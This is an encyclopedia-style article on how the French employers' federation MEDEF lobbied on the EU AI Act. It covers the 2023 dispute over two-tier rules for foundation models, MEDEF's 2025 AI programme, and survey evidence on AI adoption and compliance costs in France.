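# MEDEF, the French employers' federation, and its lobbying on the EU AI Act

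## What MEDEF is and what the AI Act asks of companies

The Mouvement des entreprises de France (MEDEF) is the largest employers' federation in France. It has its headquarters in Paris and an office in Brussels, and it represents business in lawmaking and in negotiations with trade unions over pay, pensions and unemployment insurance. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. MEDEF took a position on it in a joint letter with German industry in November 2023, in its own AI programme of February 2025, and during the effort in 2025 and 2026 to simplify and delay the law.

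### A federation of federations

MEDEF replaced the Conseil national du patronat français in 1998. Companies mostly belong to it indirectly, by joining a local MEDEF or a federation for their sector, such as banking, construction or the metal industry. These bodies make up the national organisation. *Mouvement des Entreprises de France* (2024), MEDEF's short description of itself on the European Commission's website, lists 101 professional federations, 119 territorial organisations and more than 200,000 member companies, which together have over 10 million employees. More than 200 people work for the national body.

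The 200,000 figure is MEDEF's own, and other sources differ. MEDEF's *Rapport d'activité* (2026), its June activity report, claims 240,000 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, and an 18% rise for MEDEF at the last calculation of how representative employers' bodies are. That rise would account for most of the increase from 200,000. It would not explain the figure of some 125,000 in Clean Energy Wire's *Movement of the Enterprises of France (Medef)*, an undated profile by an energy news service. None of these sources gives a counting method.

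Patrick Martin has been MEDEF's president since 2023. Fabrice Le Saché, founder of Aera Group, is vice-president for Europe and co-chairs the commission on European and international affairs. MEDEF forms its positions in such commissions, where people from member companies and federations sit with the permanent staff. The commission on digital matters and innovation covers AI. MEDEF's directory *Les commissions et comités* (February 2025) lists its co-chairs as Jean-Luc Brossard, a vice-president of the carmaker Stellantis, and Virginie Fauvel, chief executive of the software company Harvest. The commission has seven working groups, including one on data and AI, and a committee that follows digital legislation in France and the EU, whose chair is from the legal department of the defence and electronics group Thales. Large companies are prominent in these posts, although most of MEDEF's members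 are small.

### Three routes to an EU law

The Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states sit, amend and adopt them. They usually settle the final text in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between the three institutions. A national employers' federation has no formal role in this process, but it can lobby the people who take part.

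The policymakers closest to MEDEF are in the French government, and MEDEF says it is in almost weekly contact with the French authorities in Paris and Brussels. A French minister whom MEDEF convinces still needs allies in the Council, where a law such as the AI Act needs the votes of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the EU's population. France has about 15% of that population, and blocking a law takes at least four states. MEDEF's influence on the government is hard to trace from outside, because a minister who shares its position on AI may have taken it from MEDEF, from a French AI company or from the ministry's own officials.

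MEDEF also lobbies the EU institutions directly. It reports more than 130 meetings with the Commission, the Parliament and member states in the second half of 2025, on subjects ranging from customs to nuclear power, but does not say how many concerned AI. In February 2026 it took a delegation on the digital economy to Brussels. It also lobbies through joint statements with sister federations, above all the Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie (BDI), the federation of German industry.

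MEDEF also lobbies through BusinessEurope, the Brussels umbrella body of national business federations, where it is one of 42 members. It chairs BusinessEurope's industrial affairs committee and is a vice-chair of its international committee. It lists industry, energy, climate, environment and international affairs as the fields it handles there, but not digital policy. MEDEF's experts contribute to BusinessEurope's common positions, but these are compromises among dozens of federations, so a BusinessEurope paper on the AI Act does not prove what MEDEF alone would have asked for.

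Of the two, BusinessEurope is much better documented. LobbyFacts' *BUSINESSEUROPE* (2024), a data card that reproduces the body's official declarations, lists lobbying costs of €6 million to €6.5 million for 2023, 31 lobbyists, and 451 high-level meetings with the Commission.

### What the lobbying registers record

Those declarations come from the EU Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby the EU institutions enter their aims, staff and spending. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear*, published in May 2026, counts 17,269 registrants, 47% of them companies and business associations. MEDEF is registered under number 43763731235-75. Registrants declare one annual amount for all their EU lobbying, so even a fully accurate entry would not show what MEDEF spent on the AI Act.

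An older figure comes from Regards Citoyens (2016), a French transparency group, which noted a European lobbying budget of €700,000 for MEDEF and no declared budget for the National Assembly. That was five years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the figure is a poor guide to MEDEF's spending today. LobbyControl (2026), a German watchdog, counts 173 companies and industry associations that declare €1 million or more a year, and €700,000 would be too little to put MEDEF among them. Some of MEDEF's member bodies file separately. LobbyFacts' *France Industrie* lists that grouping of industrial companies and federations as spending €100,000 to €199,999 in 2023, with four lobbyists, most of them part-time. Adding that spending to MEDEF's total would attribute to MEDEF work it may not have directed.

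France has its own lobbying register, kept by the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), which oversees ethics in public office. According to HATVP's *Représentants d'intérêts* (2025), the register is meant to inform citizens about relations between lobbyists and public officials when decisions are being prepared. Under HATVP's list of exemptions, employers' organisations need not register for what they do within "dialogue social", the formal talks between employers, unions and the state. These talks are a large part of MEDEF's dealings with ministers. Lobbying on an AI safety law hardly fits the exemption, but French declarations also give spending as a single annual range rather than for each law.

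MEDEF itself is therefore the more informative source on its AI work. In June 2026 it said that its committee on digital regulation works on the AI Act and other texts, answers consultations, attends hearings, and talks to the EU institutions and French regulators such as the data protection authority. MEDEF is an interested party and wrote this description for the members who pay for the work. The description gives no dates or names.

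Official records of meetings are also incomplete. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found that the public website of the EU register lacked important data, including individual meetings with members of the European Parliament. Even when a meeting is known, its content may not be. In January 2025 Verheecke (2025), in *Meeting between Séjourné and MEDEF*, asked the Commission for all documents on a meeting of 15 December 2024 between the federation and Stéphane Séjourné. Séjourné, a former French foreign minister, had become the Commissioner for industry two weeks before the meeting. The Commission extended its deadline, saying it had large files to examine, and then replied with three attachments. The public website hosting the request lists it as partially successful. The letters exchanged do not mention AI or any other subject of the conversation, and the AI Act was mainly the responsibility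 of another Commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. The meeting is good evidence that MEDEF had access to a senior Commissioner early in his term, but it should not be counted as lobbying on the AI Act.

### Rules for uses, and later for models

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal followed the approach of EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a lift or a toy against legal requirements before selling it. How strict the duties were depended on what an AI system was for.

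The AI Act bans a few practices, including social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, software that infers people's emotions at work. It places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some of these are safety parts of products that already need an outside inspection under EU law, such as certain machines and medical devices. Others serve purposes in eight listed areas, including hiring and managing staff, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and policing. Lighter rules require that chatbot users be told they are dealing with a machine and that anyone who publishes a deepfake disclose it. The Act places no specific duties on other systems, such as spam filters or software that forecasts a warehouse's stock.

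This scheme did not fit foundation models, which can write a poem, sort job applications or produce computer code depending on what developers build on them, and the 2021 proposal contained no rules for them. The Council adopted its position in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, and Parliament followed in June 2023 with duties for the models. After a dispute over how far these duties should go, the negotiators reached agreement in December 2023. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May.

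The final Act calls them general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. All their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

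### Who has to do what

For most companies, the important distinction is between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional activity.

If a supermarket chain buys software to rank job applicants, and the software company built it on a third company's language model, all three companies have duties under the Act. The company that supplies the language model has the duties of a GPAI model provider. The software company is the provider of a high-risk system, so it must manage risks, check the quality of its data, write the technical file, make human oversight possible, assess the system's conformity with the Act and register it in an EU database. The supermarket chain, as the deployer, must follow the instructions for use, put competent people in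 charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell both its staff representatives and the applicants that it uses the system.

If the chain adapts an ordinary chatbot to rank the applicants instead of using the specialised software, it gives the system a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties itself. A small company could do this without noticing. Fines for breaching most duties go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

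The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and harmonised standards are meant to fill in the detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standards are voluntary, but without them each provider must work out for itself what is accurate enough and defend the answer to an inspector, so their timing matters a great deal to industry.

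The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was due to apply in stages. A 2026 amending regulation, the AI omnibus, postponed some of those stages.

| Date in the 2024 text | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans; duty of providers and deployers to see that their staff understand AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk systems in the eight listed areas |
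| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law; GPAI models already on sale before August 2025 must comply |

### Where MEDEF's members stand

Most companies in MEDEF probably resemble the supermarket chain more than the model developer, since its members are mainly small and medium-sized firms from every trade. This fits MEDEF's forecast in *Intelligence artificielle* (2025), its February programme, that smaller companies will probably soon adopt cloud software and online generative AI services, while AI custom-built for each company remains a distant prospect. Martin gives his own family business, a nearly two-hundred-year-old distributor of supplies to builders and industry, as an example of a company that has adopted AI.

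Such companies do not necessarily want the same things as developers of large models. Somebody along the chain has to find out what a model can and cannot safely do. If the law requires little of the developer, the software house has less to put in its technical file and the customer knows less about what it is buying, so strict rules for models can reduce work and legal risk further down the chain. But user companies pay for the rules through higher prices, and they lose if developers hold back products from Europe. MEDEF also represents suppliers. Software and digital service companies belong to it through the Syntec federation, and members such as Thales build AI systems. When MEDEF opposed the stricter proposals for foundation models in November 2023, it was choosing among its own members' interests.

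## The November 2023 letter against two-tier rules for foundation models

In November 2023 MEDEF and the BDI wrote to the AI Act's negotiators to oppose the two-tier approach, which would have placed basic duties on all foundation models and stricter duties on the most capable ones. The letter became public on 17 November through *AI Act* (2023), an article by the German news service Table.Media. Without signing up, readers can see only a headline about industry wanting a new approach to foundation models and one sentence naming the two federations, the letter's recipients and the rules it opposed. The letter itself does not seem to be publicly available.

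MEDEF's arguments in the letter are therefore unknown, as is whether it proposed an alternative or asked for anything on behalf of companies that use models without building them. The BDI had published its own views two months earlier, but MEDEF did not sign that paper, so it is not reliable evidence of what MEDEF argued in the letter.

### The weeks around the letter

In June 2023 the European Parliament asked for obligations on all foundation models. By the trilogue of 24 October, a compromise seemed close. According to Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm that followed the talks, Parliament was ready to accept a tiered system instead of uniform rules. The tiered system would mainly affect the leading developers, most of them outside Europe. Spain, which held the Council presidency and negotiated for the member states, presented a draft on 5 November.

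On 30 October, the French, German and Italian economy ministers, Bruno Le Maire, Robert Habeck and Adolfo Urso, met in Rome and called on the EU to put AI at the heart of its industrial strategy. The details of the meeting that Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, made public concern industrial policy and don't mention foundation models. The meeting shows that the three governments were coordinating on AI, but not that they had already agreed to oppose two-tier rules for foundation models.

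They did so in the second week of November. Taylor Wessing dates the break to 9 November, when several states spoke against any rules for foundation models at a meeting of a Council working party on telecommunications. It adds that Parliament's representatives ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Bertuzzi's report for the news site Euractiv, *EU's AI Act negotiations hit the brakes over foundation models*, puts the collapse on Friday 10 November. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, also remembered leaving the room on the Friday, according to *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Most likely the governments objected on the Thursday and Parliament's side walked out a day later.

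France seems to have led the opposition. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes Euractiv's 10 November report that opposition had mounted from France, which then gained support from Germany and Italy. IAPP names both France and Germany as leaders and reports their argument that the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral, a Paris developer of language models founded that spring. Mangin's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, a preview of a technical meeting on 14 November, also lists France and Germany among the states already against the Spanish approach.

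This was a change of course for France. During its Council presidency in 2022, the Council had added duties for general-purpose AI that might be used in high-risk systems, and the member states unanimously adopted their common position that December.

The National Assembly's committee on European affairs took up the AI Act on 15 November. In *L’harmonisation des règles concernant l’intelligence artificielle*, its rapporteur, Le Grip (2023), told the committee that rules for foundation models should rest on proven risks, and that excessive constraints so far up the value chain could prevent an ecosystem from emerging. Le Grip belonged to President Macron's party, and her warning was close to the government's line. But the opinion the committee adopted does not mention foundation models, so it is poor evidence that the Assembly backed the government on this point. In it, the committee asks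 for rules that take account of company size and for a clause on revising the law, and welcomes the progress made in the trilogues.

Two days later Table.Media reported the MEDEF and BDI letter, and on Saturday 18 November the three governments circulated their joint paper. France had been resisting for at least a week by the time the letter appeared, and three governments could hardly have drafted and agreed a common text overnight. The letter is therefore evidence that MEDEF supported the French position, but not that MEDEF was its source. MEDEF may have pressed its view on ministers earlier in the autumn, but no public record of this has been found, and Taylor Wessing attributes the governments' change of position to pressure from two AI developers, Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha.

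The letter could still have been useful to the governments, because it went to the negotiators, and Parliament, the Commission and the Spanish presidency all still wanted two tiers. France, Germany and Italy together have almost half the EU's population, though they needed a fourth state to formally block a text. On 21 November, Table.Media saw no qualified majority in the Council for statutory rules on foundation models.

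### Two tiers or a code of conduct

The Spanish draft of 5 November would have required the developer of any foundation model to document what the model could and could not do and to show compliance with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in a public EU database, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. The draft did not define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do that within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself.

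France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a two-page paper. They called it "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would have to publish a data sheet, called a model card, for each model. Following existing practice among developers, the card might list the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended uses, the known limits, and the results of bias studies and of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Codes of conduct would govern the rest. An AI governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations. No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches of the transparency rules, the EU could create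 penalties after an observation period and an impact assessment.

Suppose a software company in Lyon uses a much larger firm's model to build a program that marks entrance exams, and sells the program to training colleges. Because the marks decide who is admitted, the program is a high-risk system, and under either scheme the company must test it, document it and take responsibility for it. The schemes differ in what the company can expect from the larger firm.

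Under the two-tier rules, the law would have required the developer to provide documentation and, for a model in the upper tier, to look for serious risks and give auditors access. Under mandatory self-regulation, the Lyon company would have had the model card. If the program marked down candidates whose first language was not French and the card omitted that weakness, the company could have complained to the governance body, which might have published the complaint. It could also have tried to get better information by contract. The developer would not have been fined, and the Lyon company would still have had to explain the marks to its own inspector.

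### Why industry wanted rules for uses

Several business bodies published letters that autumn with the arguments missing from the summary of the MEDEF and BDI letter. None of these bodies speaks for MEDEF.

They argued mainly that a model has no single use and therefore no single level of risk. In October the French and German digital industry associations, Numeum and Bitkom, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Act in the Trilogue Negotations* (2023) that a risk arises only in a specific use case, and that rules for models as such would abandon the basic idea of the AI Act. In its September paper, *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), the BDI had argued in more detail that a developer often cannot know what its customers will do with a model, and so cannot reduce the risks of those uses even if it wants to. The same model may be used to write restaurant menus and to summarise a hospital's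 patient files. If the law makes the developer responsible for every possible use, the duty has no limit. The hospital's software supplier, by contrast, knows what the system is for and can test it for that use.

On 23 November, the European digital industry federation DIGITALEUROPE and its national members also objected to the line between the tiers. Their *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) argues that nobody can measure whether a model is "very capable" or "high-impact", and that such a concept would not stay valid for long. The 18 months that the Council wanted to give the Commission lend this objection some weight, because lawmakers were proposing a stricter tier before they could say which models belonged in it.

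The 33 signatories of DIGITALEUROPE's letter, who included Numeum and Bitkom but neither MEDEF nor the BDI, also wrote that only 8% of European companies used AI and that barely 3% of the world's AI unicorns (start-ups valued at over a billion dollars) came from the EU. New companies were appearing, and the signatories asked lawmakers not to "regulate them out of existence". Aleph Alpha had just received $500 million in funding commitments, and its supporters feared that the rules would slow it down just as it was beginning to catch up.

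This last argument is the weakest of the three. A stricter tier for the most powerful models would have applied mainly to American companies, and self-regulation would have spared those companies too. Fortune (2023) used OpenAI as its example of a developer that would regulate itself under the three governments' plan. DIGITALEUROPE also warned that a company of 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to bring one AI product to market. That estimate comes from a study for the original proposal, which had no rules for foundation models, so it reflects the cost of the product rules that the industry bodies wanted to keep as the core of the law.

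Most of these bodies did want something from model developers, namely information:

| Body | What developers should give companies further down the chain |
|---|---|
| Bitkom and Numeum | If lawmakers regulate general-purpose systems at all, an exchange of information that lets the final provider comply |
| BDI | Limited duties to inform, for instance to help explain a system's results |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Information sharing, cooperation and help with compliance, with companies free to divide responsibilities |
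| European Round Table for Industry | A duty to share details of data, parameters and evaluation tests |
| BusinessEurope | A duty to give the next party what it needs to comply |

The most specific request came from users. The European Round Table for Industry (2023), a forum of 60 chief executives and chairs of large industrial companies, rejected a stricter tier of obligations for foundation models on 24 November. But in the same letter it wrote that developers "should be obliged" to tell downstream companies what data they had trained the model on, how they had processed that data, and how they had tested the model. This would itself be a legal duty on models, whatever their use, and would require more disclosure than the three governments had listed for their model cards.

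BusinessEurope published its statement, *The AI Act's Final Stretch* (2023), on 29 November, twelve days after the letter became public. It complained that the latest proposals had emerged abruptly and that "systemic risk" would be added to several other legal notions of risk already in the text. A footnote records that Confindustria, the Italian federation, had found no common position among its members. The statement lists no such reservation from MEDEF, which suggests that MEDEF found it acceptable but does not mean that the wording was MEDEF's own.

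Opposition to rules for foundation models was common in business, but some organisations wanted more than information from developers. In an undated paper, DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, favoured a moderate approach that would neither release model developers from responsibility nor overregulate the start of the value chain. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller digital companies, called for requirements on foundation models.

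### Who would have carried the burden

The critics answered that if developers had few duties, the companies that used their models would have to make up for it. Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) and eleven other AI specialists made this case in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle*, published in Le Monde on 27 November. They described foundation models as unreliable and poorly understood even by their designers. They argued that French and European industry had built its success on safe and dependable products in fields such as aircraft, cars, health and energy, and would now risk being held solely responsible for faults in components it had not made. They expected binding rules to help European developers as well, because compliance would serve as a mark of trust.

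Bareis (2023) made the point about costs most bluntly in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, writing that the three governments would shift all compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of downstream users, public agencies and smaller firms. He also dismissed their plan as lofty principles with no external check and no sanctions. That is too harsh, because the governments' paper provided for a body that could check the model cards and left room for later penalties. But neither the checks nor the penalties were certain, and a developer that ignored the code would have risked little more than bad publicity for some years.

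Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models tried to estimate what the duties would cost. Stanford CRFM (2023) judged the extra cost of each proposed disclosure for all models to be minimal or modest, since a developer already knows how large its model is, how much computing power it used and how well it performs. It called on developers who complained of high costs to say which items were so onerous. The estimate excludes legal staff, and the researchers conceded that it could be wrong in practice. They could give no confident figure for the stricter tier, but expected the cost to be small compared with that of building such a model. The two-tier dispute was largely about those stricter duties, so the estimate is less conclusive than it appears.

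They had a more original answer to the measurement problem, which was to sort models by impact instead of capability. Impact could be measured, for example, by the number of paying customers, of applications built on a model, or of people using those applications. Regulators can count these, although the researchers admitted that this is harder for models that anyone can download. They did not propose a threshold. They also doubted that downstream companies could protect themselves by contract, as Bitkom and Numeum wanted, because model developers often have more bargaining power. The BDI had made a similar observation in September, when it asked for larger companies as well as small ones to be protected against unfair contract terms.

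Most of MEDEF's members are downstream companies, and MEDEF addressed them as such in its 2025 programme, which includes a practical guide to adopting AI. The critics' argument applies only weakly to many of these members. A builder who drafts quotations with a chatbot has no high-risk duties, no matter who regulates the model. The argument applies much more strongly to the Lyon company and to any firm that adapts a general model for hiring or lending. Under two-tier rules, such firms would have kept their own duties, but their supplier would have had legal duties too.

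### The December deal and the rules in force

The Commission had offered a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers, softened the duties and replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". By 27 November the negotiators had still made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The next day the Spanish presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a new draft (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). The final trilogue opened on 6 December and produced an agreement late on 8 December.

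| | Three governments, 18 November | Presidency draft, 28 November | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Model card | Documentation, evaluation, information for downstream firms, copyright policy, summary of training data | Much the same, but without a separate duty to evaluate |
| Stricter tier | None | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents, protect the model | The same, plus evaluation and adversarial testing |
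| Presumed to be in the stricter tier | Not applicable | Over 10^26 operations in training, or 10,000 business users | Over 10^25 operations in training |
| Codes | Main instrument | A way to show compliance | A way to show compliance |

The number of operations measures how much computation went into training a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would have taken about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the final threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would be just above. Developers can calculate this before training begins, which resolves the complaint that a tier cannot be measured. The complaint about capability remains, since a better-trained model may do more with fewer operations.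 The threshold also fell by a factor of ten in under two weeks, which suggests that it was based more on bargaining than on science. The Act partly addresses these problems by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate models below it, using criteria that include the number of business users. It also lets the developer of a model above the threshold argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

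Parliament obtained binding duties, a stricter tier and fines. The three governments got codes of practice as a route to compliance, a short list of duties for ordinary models, and exemptions for open-source models without systemic risk, which suited Mistral. Downstream companies won a legal right to the information they need to understand a model and meet their own obligations, which both the critics and most of the industry bodies had asked for. MEDEF and the BDI did not get their only public demand, because the Act has two tiers.

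The argument then moved to the code of practice. In March 2025 Benifei and Artigas (2025), who had led the negotiations for Parliament and the Spanish presidency respectively, joined other negotiators in urging Commissioner Virkkunen to reject any code that did not reflect the mandatory duties on systemic risk. The BDI, which would publish a joint AI paper with MEDEF that September, asked in *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook* for new systemic-risk thresholds and for a code that did not shift responsibility from model providers to the companies that fine-tune or use their models. The BDI's concern was close to the critics' warning in 2023, although it was writing only for German industry.

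In July 2025, Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that some 50 business leaders had asked for a two-year delay, but the duties for new models began to apply on schedule that August. The Commission has been able to fine developers that breach them since 2 August 2026.

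## MEDEF's 2025 programme for AI and its case for competitiveness

On 9 February 2025, the day before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris, MEDEF published ten proposals on AI addressed to political leaders. Unlike the letter of November 2023, the full programme is public, and it is the best evidence of what MEDEF wanted on AI when it wrote without a partner federation.

### Twenty stops and fifty hours of hearings

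MEDEF drew its proposals partly from a "Tour de France de l'IA", which it ran with Numeum. The tour made 20 stops between 30 October 2024 and 4 February 2025, starting in Réunion, and attracted more than 3,000 participants. In their announcement, Numeum and MEDEF (2024) contrasted the 19% of French companies that used AI with an EU target of 75% by 2030. They planned to use what they heard for their contribution to the summit.

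The tour was meant to promote AI as well as gather opinions. Martin writes in the preface that MEDEF wanted to correct the belief that AI is only for technology companies. Numeum also had an interest in the result, since its members sell software and digital services. People who came to such events were probably keener on AI than the average employer. MEDEF collected 110 accounts from entrepreneurs but did not state in its report how many named regulation, cost or anything else as an obstacle.

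MEDEF also held 50 hours of hearings with about 30 experts. They included the head of public affairs at Mistral AI, people from Stellantis, STMicroelectronics, Nokia and Vivendi, three consultants from Roland Berger and one from BCG X. Federations for construction, insurance, metalworking and pharmaceuticals also took part. Seven of the experts belonged to MEDEF's own digital commission. The list includes a few academics, such as the scientific director of LaborIA, a public laboratory that studies AI at work, but no trade union, consumer body or civil rights group. This is normal for an employers' federation preparing its own position, but it means the report's "shared findings" mostly reflect the views of business.

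### Money, data centres and training

MEDEF's largest demands are for funding, and it took them from the government's own AI commission. It wants a €10 billion investment fund called "France & IA", with €7 billion from corporate investors and €3 billion from the state, to back start-ups and help smaller companies adopt AI. It also wants €5 billion of investment a year for five years. MEDEF complained that nothing had come of several measures President Macron announced in May 2024, including at least €4 billion for AI.

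MEDEF asked for data centres to be given the status of "project of major national interest" and exempted from parts of the planning and environmental codes. A bill then before the French Parliament would have given large data centres that status, and MEDEF called its adoption imperative. This is the report's clearest demand for lighter regulation, and it concerns French rules on buildings and land.

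MEDEF wants to train 300,000 people a year, in three equal groups. The first is young people steered towards scientific careers, who would not necessarily study AI. The second is AI experts trained in higher education, about three times the existing number of students in AI and computer science. The third is employees, who would use their personal training accounts. MEDEF also wants lessons on AI from the first year of secondary school.

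The remaining main proposals are more modest. MEDEF suggests a directory of standard AI tools for small companies, mentoring between companies, charters of good practice for staff, and a chief data and AI officer in each company that can use one. The report also makes 15 supplementary proposals, bringing the total to 25.

### One sentence on the AI Act

MEDEF assesses the AI Act in a single sentence, describing it as the first regulation of its kind to cover several countries and a first step on ethics and the uses of AI. That sentence opens a passage on American leadership and European delay. The next sentence, which begins with "nevertheless", is about investment.

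Le Saché also warns that excessive EU regulation could compromise innovation, and asks for a balance between desirable rules and burdensome ones. He does not name the AI Act or say which rules are excessive. Elsewhere, MEDEF treats compliance as a management task, saying that the staff charters should emphasise it and the chief data and AI officer should oversee it.

MEDEF does not ask the EU to amend or delay the Act in any of the report's ten main proposals. This may be because the report was written mainly for French politicians, who cannot change an EU law by themselves, although MEDEF does make other requests of the EU in it. It wants the EU to create its planned competitiveness fund before the next long-term budget starts in 2028, and the Commission to publish its AI strategy without delay.

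In one supplementary proposal, MEDEF even calls for more regulation. It wants public support for watermarking, which marks digital content so that others can trace its origin, and a regulatory framework to standardise and certify the technology. It adds that a legal requirement to make some content traceable, such as media and advertising, would help combat deepfakes and protect intellectual property. The AI Act already contained duties to mark AI-generated content, due to apply from August 2026. MEDEF also has a commercial reason for the proposal, because it expects French cybersecurity companies to benefit.

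### Does regulation explain Europe's delay?

MEDEF mostly uses investment figures to show Europe's delay in AI. In 2023, investors put 18 times as much into AI in the United States as in Europe, and nearly nine times as much as in China. American organisations produced 61 leading models that year, against 21 from the EU and 15 from China. The AI Act cannot have caused much of this gap, since its first duties began to apply only a week before MEDEF published the report. The 2021 proposal for the Act or older data protection laws could have put investors off, but MEDEF offers no evidence that they did. In the report, Robin Rivaton, a company head who was an ambassador for the tour, attributes the delay mainly to Europe's technology sector being much smaller than North America's.

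The tour also revealed practical obstacles to AI adoption. Companies often did not know whom to ask, which tools to choose or where to find the resources for a plan. Small firms also worried about cybersecurity and what happened to their data.

Two large surveys allow a better test. *Le taux d'usage de l'intelligence artificielle multiplié par trois*, published in July 2026 by Insee, the national statistics institute, covers 11,000 companies with at least ten employees in early 2025. *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports the answers that some 7,000 companies with at least 20 employees gave the Banque de France in early 2026. Companies could name more than one obstacle.

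| Obstacle (% of companies) | Insee: not using AI | Insee: using AI | Genre and Parpais: not using AI | Genre and Parpais: using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use for it, or no clear use case | 71 | not reported | 49 | 29 |
| Lack of expertise or skills | 54 | 53 | 24 | 33 |
| Data protection and privacy | 38 | 43 | 11 | 27 |
| Unclear law or legal consequences | 38 | 42 | 7 | 15 |
| Cost | 32 | 33 | 9 | 17 |

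Insee found that 18% of companies used AI, and a year later the Banque de France reported 67% for generative AI alone. The two figures are not comparable, because Insee leaves out very occasional use by individual employees, while the Banque de France includes experiments and excludes the smallest firms. Both surveys show that companies without AI mostly see no use for it or lack the skills. Companies cite legal reasons less often, and they cite data protection, which has its own EU law, at least as often as legal uncertainty. The Banque de France questionnaire labels data protection and privacy "regulatory obstacles", so its 27% figure for that answer does not measure companies' views on the AI Act.

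Comparisons within the EU also weaken the argument. Mouabbi and Stumpner (2026), in *Entreprises françaises*, used a European Central Bank survey of 12 countries and found that 23% of French companies made moderate or significant use of AI, against 46% in Germany and 44% in Spain. The same AI Act applies in all three countries. The French sample had only 625 companies, and Insee found a smaller gap, with France at 18%, the EU at 20% and Germany at 26%. In Denmark, Finland, Sweden and the Benelux countries, Insee's figures range from 33% to 42%. Mouabbi and Stumpner found no clear reason why France lags, although French companies mentioned data, privacy and ethics slightly more often than others did. National authorities may apply EU law differently, so these comparisons do not rule out a legal cause. They also cannot explain the gap with the United States.

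Adopting AI also does not by itself make a company more competitive. MEDEF cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI could raise workplace productivity by 20% to 30%, but in the Banque de France survey, only 31% of companies using generative AI had seen any productivity gain. According to Reuters' *French mid-sized firms adopt AI but see few gains, survey shows* (2026), the state-backed bank Bpifrance found that only 17% of mid-sized companies using the technology reported saving time. MEDEF's proposals for training and ready-made tools fit this evidence better than its vice-president's warning about excessive regulation.

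### The case for compliance costs

Surveys of this kind can understate legal obstacles. A company that has never tried AI has little reason to study the law, and Genre and Parpais found that users were about twice as likely as non-users to mention legal uncertainty. In Insee's survey, half of the large companies without AI cited it, compared with 36% of those with fewer than 50 employees. Legal concerns therefore seem to grow with a company's size and its experience of AI. The surveys also cover the use of AI in a business, so they provide little information about products that manufacturers decided not to develop.

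In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), director general of the industry federation DIGITALEUROPE, gives the example of a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but abandoned the project after examining the AI Act's requirements for documentation, testing and monitoring. She does not name the company, so nobody can check how much of the work the Act required. The data protection assessments she lists, for instance, come mainly from another law. But the case is plausible, and adoption figures cannot show this kind of loss.

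Her cost estimates are less solid. She puts the initial cost for a company of 50 people at between €320,000, roughly DIGITALEUROPE's 2023 figure, and €600,000. She seems to have reached the upper figure by adding three items from a German AI association's study, one of which she describes in her own note as an annual operating cost. The Commission originally estimated a far lower cost of no more than €10,000 per company, according to Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The Commission has since conceded that several of its estimates could be too low.

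The figures probably differ partly because they include different costs. Setting up a complete quality management system is expensive for a company that has none, but a medical device maker already needs one under medical device law. Its real cost should be well below €320,000 and may be well above €10,000.

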